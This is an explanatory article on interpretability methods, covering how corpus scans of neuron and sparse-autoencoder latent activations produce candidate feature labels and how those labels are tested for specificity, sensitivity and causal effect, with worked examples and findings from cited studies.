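# Validating candidate features found by scanning neuron activations across many inputs

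## How scanning a corpus of inputs produces candidate features

A neural network computes a very large number of intermediate values as it turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those values stand for and how the network uses them. They often begin with a corpus scan, in which they run the network on a large collection of inputs, record the intermediate values, pick out the inputs on which one value is highest, and look for something those inputs share. If the top twenty inputs all come from leases and sales agreements, the obvious label for that value is "legal contracts".

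The label a scan produces is still a guess. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe network analysis as a cycle of splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. They add that researchers have commonly treated descriptions as conclusions. A scan yields descriptions, and many of the errors that later tests have to catch come from small choices about what to record and how to rank it.

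### Neurons, directions and latents

Each layer of a network takes in the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and passes on a new list. A neuron produces one number in the new list, called its activation, by multiplying each incoming number by a weight learned in training, adding up the products, and applying a simple function to the sum. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products add up to 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

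A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a new activation at every token. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A corpus scan shows which inputs make a neuron fire, but not what the neuron adds to that total when it does.

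A network may represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons rather than in a single neuron. Researchers call such a pattern a direction. It is a list of weights, one per neuron, and its activation on a token is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, a direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has an activation of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Because a direction has one activation per token, researchers can scan it the same way they scan a neuron.

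Researchers looked beyond individual neurons partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on inputs with no apparent connection. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page), a mixture that no short label covers. One explanation they considered is superposition, the idea that a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own direction and only a few concepts occur at a time.

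If superposition is right, somebody has to find the directions, and nobody knows in advance what they are. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler model that learns to rewrite the network's activations as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of neuron activations on one token, b is a constant, each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, and each f is the strength of that direction on this token. The SAE computes every f from x with a weighted sum and a ReLU, so no f is negative. Training penalises the squared difference between x and its rewritten version, and also the total of all the f values. The second penalty pushes most f values to zero, so each token's activations are rewritten using only a few directions from a large set, whose members are called latents. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons. They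 trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on activations from eight billion tokens, and looked most closely at a set of 4,096 latents.

SAE latents became the usual objects to scan, but researchers now dispute whether they are better units than neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, favor neurons. The scan works the same way in either case, because neurons, directions and latents all give one number per token, and "unit" here means any of them.

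### Choosing the corpus and recording activations

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a full scan in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They took ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a text collection with a mix of sources similar to language model training data, and cut them into 256-token passages. Then they ran two language models over the passages and recorded the activations of SAE latents.

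The researchers' choice of text affected which latents fired. One SAE, for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had about 131,000 latents per layer. On average, 15% of these never fired in the ten million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When the researchers switched to the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's own training text, only 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times. Passage length also mattered. With passages of 1,024 tokens, as in the SAE's training, 5% never fired. A latent that never fires in a scan may therefore respond to a kind of text that the corpus lacks. A unit that does fire can also show different patterns in different corpora.

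Recording the activations is simple, but 131,000 latents and ten million tokens produce about 1.3 trillion of them. Most are zero. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues scanned, fewer than 60 latents were active on any token, which leaves at most 600 million numbers to keep for one layer. Every passage starts with a special marker, and the researchers left out its activations when they wrote labels because the Gemma SAEs had not been trained on activations from that marker.

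Neurons often take small non-zero values on ordinary text, so any claim about what a neuron fires on assumes a threshold, which researchers also need to state. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) divided each activation by the neuron's highest activation on the model's training text and counted the neuron as firing if the result exceeded 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, the same neuron would count as firing on more text, and possibly on different kinds of text.

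### Reducing a passage to one number

A passage of 200 tokens gives 200 activations per unit. To compare passages, researchers reduce each unit's activations to one number per passage, usually the maximum or the average.

Ranking passages by a unit's maximum activation can give the opposite order from ranking them by its average activation. Suppose a unit has activation 8 on one token of a 200-token passage and zero on the rest, so its maximum is 8 and its average is 0.04. In a second passage, its activation is 0.5 on every token, so its maximum and average are both 0.5. The first passage ranks higher by maximum, but the second ranks higher by average. The maximum favours units that react to single words, while the average favours units that stay on throughout a text in a certain language, style or subject.

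Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used the maximum activation across a text's tokens as the score. They wanted to keep the most prominent activation and make the score less sensitive to text length and to repeats of the same cue. Length can still raise the score, because a longer passage gives a unit more tokens on which to reach a high value, so passages of equal length are safer.

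Averaging a latent's activation over many tokens can hide brief activity. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for latents connected with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They expected these latents to be active early in the generated text and noted that including later tokens in the average may dilute the signal. For example, a latent with activation 5 on the first ten tokens and zero afterwards averages 5 over those ten tokens but only 0.25 over two hundred.

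### Ranking the inputs of one unit

Once each passage has a single number for a given unit, the researcher can sort the passages by that number. The highest-ranked passages are the unit's top-activating examples. Sorting by highest activation is the older of the two main ranking rules and still the most common. Neuroscope, the collection of scan results that Foote and colleagues used, lists the twenty prompts that contain each neuron's highest activations on any token.

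The website Neuronpedia publishes results of this kind for SAE latents. Its page on latent 76189, from layer 17 of an SAE for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, reports a scan of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from the SlimPajama corpus. A language model labelled the latent "words related to describing and categorizing". This label is typical, and it shows how vague a label can be, since a great many words describe or categorise something.

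The inputs that activate a unit most strongly show only a small and unusual part of what it does. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on these inputs with labels based on examples from the whole range of activations. Labels from the strongest examples were often more concise and specific, but did not cover weaker activations. Labels from examples spread evenly over the range were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. Both methods have drawbacks, and a label is hard to interpret without a record of which examples its writer saw.

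Sharkey and colleagues list further problems with top-activating examples. People tend to find concepts they already have, even where the network uses others. A unit's apparent meaning can also depend on which texts were selected. And researchers can often find a plausible interpretation for an arbitrary direction, so a convincing list of examples is weak evidence that the unit is a real part of the network's computation.

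### Ranking units by the difference between two sets of inputs

Often the researcher starts from a concept rather than a unit and looks for the units associated with it. The researcher collects one set of inputs that contain the concept and another set that don't, then scores every unit by how differently it fires on the two sets.

The plainest score is the difference between the two average activations, which *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* uses, ignoring its sign. It has the drawback that units differ in scale. A unit whose activations run into the hundreds can show a large difference that amounts to little beside its usual variation. Ma and colleagues therefore use Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the typical spread of the activations:

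d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean activations on the two sets, and s is the pooled standard deviation:

s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of passages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations within each set.

In an invented example, each set has five passages, and a unit's score on a passage is its maximum activation there. The unit scores 4, 6, 2, 5 and 3 on the contracts, with a mean of 4, and 0, 4, 1, 0 and 5 on the ordinary passages, with a mean of 2. The squared distances from the mean are 0, 4, 4, 1 and 1 for the contracts, which add up to 10, and 4, 4, 1, 4 and 9 for the ordinary passages, which add up to 22. These totals are the two terms in the numerator under the root, so s = √(32 / 8) = 2. Then d = (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, which means the two means are one standard deviation apart. If every activation were ten times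 as large, the difference between the means and s would both grow from 2 to 20, so d would still be 1.

By the usual convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so d = 1 is large. But one of the ordinary passages scores 5, and only one contract scores higher. A unit can rank high in this ranking and still fire strongly on plenty of text where the concept is absent.

Ma and colleagues checked their ranking with two other scores. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passage from the first set scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the second, with ties counting half. In the invented example, the contract scores higher in 18 of the 25 possible pairs and ties in 2, which gives 19 / 25 = 0.76, where 0.5 would mean no separation. The activation frequency ratio is how often the unit fires on the first set divided by how often it fires on the second.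 With a threshold of 1, the invented unit fires on all five contracts and on two of the five ordinary passages, a ratio of 2.5. The researchers reported consistent results with all three scores. That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but all three scores are computed from the same two sets of text. If the sets differ in vocabulary or style as well as in the concept, units that respond to those differences will score well on all three.

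After ranking the latents, Ma and colleagues kept the hundred with the highest d as candidates. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAE had 32,768 latents, those hundred had an average d of 0.85 on one collection of reasoning texts and 1.02 on another. Such a rule always returns a hundred latents, even when the network has none for the concept. The researchers therefore treat the correlations as hypotheses, and require a reasoning feature to stay inactive on text that only sounds like reasoning and to remain active when the reasoning is paraphrased.

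Some studies refine the list before testing it. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) filtered out noisy latents, put the rest on a common scale, and kept between 16 and 256 latents that differed most between two labelled classes of text. It then trained a classifier to tell the classes apart from these latents alone, with a penalty that drives many of the classifier's weights to zero, and ordered the latents by their median rank across several fits. Latents that only repeat information from another latent tend to rank lower. Feucht and Bau describe a similar method, sparse probing, which restricts the classifier to a few neurons or just one. Gurnee and co-workers used it to find neurons that separate Python code from other text. These refinements improve the shortlist, but they still compare activations on labelled text and inherit any flaws in that text.

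### Letting a language model write the label

Nobody can read the top-activating examples of a million latents, so researchers usually have another language model do it. This approach goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe its steps in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 inputs and took the twenty that activated each neuron most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4 with the activation on every token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. They then gave a language model the explanation and some text, without the activations, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

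Suppose the text is the four tokens "the tenant shall indemnify", with true activations 0, 1, 9 and 4, and the simulator, given the label "legal contracts", predicts 0, 0, 8 and 6. The score is the correlation between the true and predicted activations, which here is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. Doubling all four predictions would leave the score at 0.94, because correlation depends on whether the numbers rise and fall together, not on their scale.

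Most neurons are silent on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any firings to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, which raises the scores and gives the strongest examples more weight. In a stricter test, they replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and checked how far the network's output stayed the same. This takes much more computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

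OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the model. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in three hundred, scored 0.8 or more, and labels still often fit badly. Later work made labelling cheaper. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model forty 32-token examples per latent and estimated that labelling a million latents would cost $200. They also changed the scoring task. A latent fires on less than 0.01% of the relevant text, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all, and they had the scoring model give a yes or no for each passage.

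In all these pipelines, the labelling model works from a fixed set of examples. A human researcher who saw twenty contracts would also write new text, such as a contract without the word "shall" or a recipe with it, and check the activation. MAIA, a 2024 system that Atkinson and Feucht also describe, ran this kind of experiment on units in vision models. It could retrieve the images that activated a unit most strongly, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones, and plan its next experiment from the results.

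Research agents, language models that plan and run such experiments on their own, now do this for large language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had agents label neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested the labels in several ways. A judge model that saw only the label could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair at best. Given the label, a model could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This last result matters most here because a scan alone can only test inputs that are already in the corpus. The 95% accuracy comes from a fairly easy test, since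 random text is easy to tell from, say, contracts. Comparing contracts with statutes or court judgments would test a "legal contracts" label more rigorously.

Better labels of this sort still mostly describe what makes a unit fire. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, object that descriptions drawn from activating inputs leave out the unit's role in the model's behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.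 The neuron's automated label does not mention John.

### Four claims about one unit

Suppose the twenty passages that most strongly activate a unit all come from contracts, and a language model has labelled the unit "legal contracts". A researcher might make four different claims about it, and people easily move from one to the next.

At this stage, the unit and its proposed label are a candidate feature, which has not yet been tested on new data. The claim is that the unit had high activations in a particular scan and that a person or model found "legal contracts" a fair description of the examples. This claim is hard to get wrong without misreading the list of examples.

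The unit is a confirmed contract detector only if the label holds on new data and the pattern does not come from the dataset, particular wording or chance. It can rank high in the scan without meeting these conditions. The unit may fire on all legal prose, which the scan would not reveal if the corpus contained contracts but no statutes. It may fire on the word "hereby", even outside contracts. Or the researchers may have ranked a hundred thousand units on a few dozen passages, so that at least one was bound to match the contracts by chance.

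A unit confirmed as a detector of contracts may still have no effect on the model's output, because later layers may not use it. The third claim, that the unit is a causal feature, means that altering it changes the output in the way the label predicts, and by more than matched controls do. If researchers set the unit to zero while the model continues a lease, the text should become less like a lease. If they raise its activation while the model writes a recipe, contractual language should appear. Changes of the same size to comparable units should have less effect. Whether the effect matches the label matters as much as its size. If switching the unit off made the model misspell surnames but left its leases intact, the unit would affect the output, but the label "legal contracts" would not describe that effect.

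*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes the same distinction between using a label to claim which texts activate a neuron and using it to claim that the neuron causally carries the concept. It tested the GPT-4 explanations from Bills and colleagues and found high error rates even among the most confident ones, and little evidence that the neurons causally carried the concepts. Bricken and colleagues likewise wanted a feature's effect on later layers to be interpretable and consistent with the description of when it fires.

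The strongest claim describes a mechanism, which includes what drives the causal feature, what takes input from it, and how these steps together produce a behaviour. For example, earlier neurons that fire on "party" and on numbered clauses might drive the contract unit, and later neurons might take input from it and raise the probability of "shall", making the model write in the style of a contract. This account could still be false even if every causal test came out as predicted. The neurons that raise "shall" might get their signal from elsewhere, while the contract unit makes the model refer back to terms defined earlier in the document, such as "the Lessee". Switching the unit off would make the lease less like a lease on either account, so researchers have to look at the connections between the unit and the rest of the network to tell them apart.

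## Whether the label fits: specificity and sensitivity

A unit labelled "legal contracts" may fire on plenty of text unrelated to contracts, and it may also fail to fire on most contracts. Researchers need to measure these two errors separately, because a unit can make one often and the other rarely.

### The two measures and their names

Specificity is the share of a unit's firings at which the labelled concept is present. Sensitivity is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the unit fires. If B is the number of inputs that contain the concept and also make the unit fire, then

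specificity = B / (number of inputs on which the unit fires)

sensitivity = B / (number of inputs that contain the concept)

Specificity and sensitivity both depend on the threshold for firing. Raising the threshold can only remove firings, so sensitivity either falls or stays the same. Specificity often rises, because a unit's weakest firings tend to fit its label worst, but this isn't guaranteed.

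Instead of specificity and sensitivity, machine-learning researchers usually speak of precision, the share of a predictor's positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the predictor catches. If the unit is the predictor and the concept is the truth, precision is specificity and recall is sensitivity. But many papers, including *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat the label as the predictor and the unit's firing as the thing to predict, so their "precision" is sensitivity and their "recall" is specificity. Medical testing uses "specificity" for a different quantity, the share of people without a disease who test negative.

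### What the top twenty examples leave open

Suppose a corpus of a million passages contains 1,000 contracts, and a unit fires on 900 of them and on 1% of the other 999,000 passages, or 9,990. Its sensitivity is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of the passages it fires on that are contracts, is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. By the medical definition, its specificity would be 99%, because it stays silent on 99% of the passages that are not contracts. The two specificity figures differ so much because contracts are rare, and 1% of the other passages is far more than 900.

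The top-activating examples would show none of this. Twenty passages are less than 0.2% of the unit's firings. If its activation is highest on contracts, all twenty will be contracts, and anyone who reads them will label the unit "legal contracts". A different unit might fire on those same twenty contracts and on nothing else in the corpus. Its top examples would be identical, but its specificity would be 100% and its sensitivity 2%.

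Specificity takes less work to estimate than sensitivity. A researcher can draw a hundred passages at random from the 10,890 on which the first unit fires and read them. Only about eight would be contracts, so the researcher would reject the label. Estimating sensitivity requires contracts that were found without using the unit. At one contract per thousand passages, a researcher would have to read about 100,000 random passages to collect a hundred. Most studies avoid this by using a dataset that already has labels, having a language model write new examples, or choosing passages more efficiently than at random, but each shortcut can introduce its own errors.

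### Scores that fall when the label is wrong

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the trade-off between the two measures with a neuron that fires on pets. Their corpus has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the scores of four possible labels. The last column is intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs on which the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number on which either or both are true.

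| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Specificity alone cannot separate "pet" from "animal", because every picture that makes the neuron fire shows an animal, and sensitivity alone cannot separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". A researcher who shows people the top-activating examples and asks whether the label fits is measuring specificity only on the strongest firings, so labels that are too broad pass easily.

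Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of the scores themselves. The missing-labels test takes a correct label and deletes the concept from a random half of the inputs that had it, which mimics a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test marks the concept as present on enough random inputs to double its frequency, which mimics a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests. They tried 18 scores on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units every time.

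Five of the 18 passed:

- IoU.
- F1, the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, which comes out the same whichever of them a paper calls precision.
- Pearson correlation between the unit's activations and the presence of the concept.
- Cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but skips the step of subtracting each list's average.
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that precision and recall trace out as a threshold moves.

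For the first contract unit above, F1 is 0.15 and IoU is 0.08, so either score would have shown that the label fits poorly. Plain accuracy, which failed both tests, would not have. Using the unit's firing to decide whether each passage is a contract would give the right answer 99% of the time, mostly because the unit doesn't fire on a vast number of passages that aren't contracts.

Rarity explains most of the failures. Among simulated units that fired on more than a tenth of the inputs, every score except specificity could detect a label that was too broad. As firing became rarer, the failing scores stopped detecting such labels. For example, if a unit fires on only the 1,000 contracts, broadening its label from those contracts to include 1,000 random other passages lowers sensitivity and IoU from 1 to 0.5 and correlation to about 0.71, but lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%. SAE latents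 fire rarely by design, so the choice of score matters a good deal for them.

Two of the scores that failed are also common ways of ranking units in a scan: the difference between average activations with and without the concept, and ROC-AUC computed from the activations. Both are poor at detecting labels that are too narrow. If a unit fires on all contracts and the label is only "leases", the average activation on leases is still high. The other contracts go into the comparison group, but they are so few among nearly a million passages that they barely raise its average. A researcher can therefore use such a score to find the right unit and still give it too narrow a label.

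Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units with known functions, such as the neurons in a classifier's last layer, each of which stands for one class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. Specificity alone scored 0.67. Correlation is the safest single choice because cosine similarity shifts with a neuron's average activation, a weakness that doesn't show in these average results. They add that the inputs used to score a label should not overlap with those used to write it.

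### How labels of GPT-2 neurons scored well and were still wrong

The best-known label score, from Bills and colleagues, is a correlation, but its most common form, which mixes top-activating and random passages, failed the extra-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 of each. The loose contract label wrongly covers only one passage in a thousand, so the chance that the 25 random passages include one of these is about 2.5%. Otherwise, the label gets a perfect score.

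In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the sensitivity and specificity of 300 of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8. To test sensitivity, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list twenty words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To test specificity, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

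Average sensitivity was 0.64 and average specificity 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels contained information. But half of the firings were unrelated to the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence and fired in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", missed "magenta" and fired in a sentence about somebody opening a bakery.

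The paper counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a lenient threshold for neurons that often take small values. A stricter threshold would probably have raised specificity, but it could only have lowered sensitivity, which was already poor. The labels' original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and any correlation would be weak over such a narrow range. Still, a researcher choosing among the best-scoring labels had no reason to prefer a label scoring 0.95 to one scoring 0.82.

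*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* explains how a label that is too broad can still score well, using the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues' score used five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The mistake shows only if at least one random passage contains "2001". If a fraction p of the passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the label gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time, even though the neuron doesn't fire on one of the two years in the label.

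The research group EleutherAI describes the same bias in a post on scoring SAE labels. Given a broad label, the model that simulates activations can mark the word "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation, even if the latent fires on "stop" in only some of them. Paulo and colleagues used yes-or-no judgements of whole passages, which EleutherAI calls detection. This method needs less text and a smaller model, so a researcher can test many more passages, including some on which the latent fires weakly.

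The GPT-2 study also found a limit to what better labels could have achieved. When a trained classifier used 16 neurons together to detect a concept, it reached an F1 of 0.73 with neurons whose labels matched the concept and 0.69 with neurons picked at random. A single neuron's label was informative, but information about the concept was spread so widely through the layer that almost any 16 neurons worked about as well.

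### Asking people about the whole range of activations

Human judgement is the usual standard for labels, but it is expensive to apply beyond the top examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlation between a vision neuron's activations and people's judgements of whether the labelled concept is in each image. Having people label a 50,000-image dataset for one neuron and one label would cost about $600. The researchers therefore had a cheap image model guess where the concept occurs, and chose images for people to label mainly by how much each was likely to affect the correlation. They gave the over-represented images less weight so the estimate still applied to the full dataset. This cut the number of images people had to label about thirteenfold.

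The other problem was that careless or confused raters got about 23% of their judgements wrong. When a concept is rare, most reported sightings would then be false. Among 999,000 images without the concept, one round of ratings would produce about 230,000 false sightings, compared with at most 1,000 real ones. The usual remedy is a majority vote among several raters, but *Beyond Top Activations* instead computes the probability that the concept is present, starting from how common it is. If the starting probability is 5%, the odds are 5 to 95. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number. Two votes for and one against give a probability of only 15%, although a majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Three votes out of three raise it to 66%. This method cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about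 three.

With both savings, the researchers could test 1,000 pairs of neuron and label for $2,160. They took a hundred neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, and labels from five methods, and had three people rate each of 180 images per pair. The labels were poor. Even the best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2, so its labels accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. It was also the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. Methods that use a language model to write labels, including the experimenting agent MAIA, did no better than simpler ones. The researchers partly attributed this to these methods' focus on the strongest activations, which led to labels that were too specific.

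This is consistent with the earlier finding that scores based on top examples favour broad labels, because scoring a label and writing one are different steps. A broad label passes too easily when researchers score it on top examples, but a label written from top examples can be too narrow because the writer sees only the most extreme cases. For example, a neuron that fires on water in general may have twenty top images of waterfalls, and the label "waterfalls" then gets a perfect score from anyone who looks only at those twenty.

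The study covered single-concept labels for late-layer neurons in two image models, so the correlation of 0.2 is not an estimate for language models or SAE latents. The result does suggest that the problems found in GPT-2 are not limited to that model.

### Latents that stay silent on text they should fire on

If a latent labelled "harmful requests" does not activate on half of all harmful requests, either the label is too broad or the latent detects a real category unreliably. Scores that start from a label cannot distinguish between these two cases. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) also raises this objection. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) avoided the problem by measuring sensitivity without using the label.

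For each latent, the researchers collected fifteen short texts that activate it. Ten were the strongest examples, and five more were sampled with a preference for higher activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. Given examples about watermelons, for instance, it might write about a watermelon-eating competition at a birthday party. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, the researchers also gave the model an automated label for the latent, and the new texts then activated the latent less often. They concluded that such labels are sometimes too general and imprecise.

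They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9 in a standard automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the look-alike texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between label scores and sensitivity was only 0.24.

To check whether the look-alikes really resembled a latent's real examples, Tian and colleagues had people compare new texts with those examples, without telling them where the new texts came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, the raters called 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. The raters never scored texts written for some other latent above "weakly related", so they were paying attention.

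Ten texts per latent is a small sample, and chance probably accounts for some of the 82. A latent that fires on 80% of such texts in the long run has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. If all 1,347 latents were like that, about 44 would score that low by chance. Chance cannot explain the 23 lowest-scoring latents, since the same latent would fire on two or fewer of the ten texts less than once in ten thousand tries.

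Other choices in the study may have made latents look better than they are. To be included, a latent had to fire on at least fifteen texts in two million tokens and keep firing on at least 90% of its own examples after the researchers shortened them. In the million-latent SAEs, 79% of latents failed one of these conditions. The finding that 6% of well-labelled latents have low sensitivity therefore applies only to the remaining fifth, which Tian and colleagues note may be simpler than average.

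Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, both in Gemma SAEs with 65,000 to a million latents and in seven types of smaller SAE. Researchers often prefer wide SAEs because they reconstruct a network's activations more accurately and their latents get better label scores. But each latent in a wide SAE may look cleaner in a list of top examples while firing on a smaller part of the category it seems to represent.

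### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which results from how SAEs learn. Tian and colleagues credit Chanin and co-workers with describing it. It occurs when one concept includes another, as mathematics includes algebra. The latent for mathematics fires on geometry and arithmetic but not on algebra, where a latent for algebra fires instead.

The sparsity penalty from the previous section produces this behaviour. Suppose a network represents mathematics as the direction (1, 0) and what is specific to algebra as (0, 1), so that its activations on an algebra text are (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct these with two latents, one for each direction, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. Or it could learn a single algebra latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two, and use it alone at strength 1.41. Both versions reproduce the activations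 exactly, but training favours the second because its total is lower. The algebra latent has then absorbed the mathematical part of the signal, and the mathematics latent does not activate on algebra texts.

The top examples of the mathematics latent would all be mathematics, and its specificity could be 100%. But inferring that a text contains no mathematics because the latent is inactive would be wrong for every algebra text. The network still has the mathematics signal at full strength on those texts, so the failure is in the SAE. A wider SAE has room for more narrow latents like the one for algebra, so absorption would be consistent with the decline in sensitivity with width, although the decline could have other causes.

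A neighbour cannot take over a neuron's signal in this way, because the neuron is part of the network itself and no second model has redistributed its activity. A neuron can still have low sensitivity. If one labelled "mathematics" does not activate on algebra, the label is too broad, and "geometry and arithmetic" would be more accurate.

### What the newest description tests measure

Goodfire's tests of neuron labels in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B look much stronger than anything from the GPT-2 period, with 95% accuracy in telling passages on which a neuron fires from random text. How much this implies about sensitivity depends on where the errors fall. Suppose, for illustration, that the test used equal numbers of both kinds of passage and that the errors were split evenly between them. The judge model would then accept 95% of the passages on which the neuron fires and 5% of the random ones. If the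 neuron fires on 1,000 passages in a million, the judge would accept 950 of those and 49,950 others, so the neuron would fire on fewer than 2% of the passages that seem to fit its label. The true figure may be far higher, for instance if most errors were on passages where the neuron fires. But 95% accuracy on an even mixture cannot rule out that a rarely firing neuron's label is much too broad.

The simulation test is harder to pass with a loose label, because simulating activations in the wrong places would not repair the damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues report 73% repair for strong activations. They found that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are easier to describe. Labels may well fit worse in the middle of the range. This matters less if weak activations have little effect,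 a question covered in the section on mechanisms.

Some texts that a model wrote from a label alone activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus, which is good evidence that those labels name something the neurons respond to. These texts don't measure sensitivity, because a model trying to maximize activation can combine many cues in one text, and the neuron may not fire on ordinary text about the same subject. They also don't show which other subjects the neuron fires on, an objection that Oikarinen and colleagues make to all tests that rely on generated inputs. If a neuron labeled as responding to contracts also fires on recipes, a model asked to write contracts will never produce those recipes, so the test won't show that the label is too narrow. Some of the Qwen neurons do fire on more than one kind of text, although most fire mainly on one.

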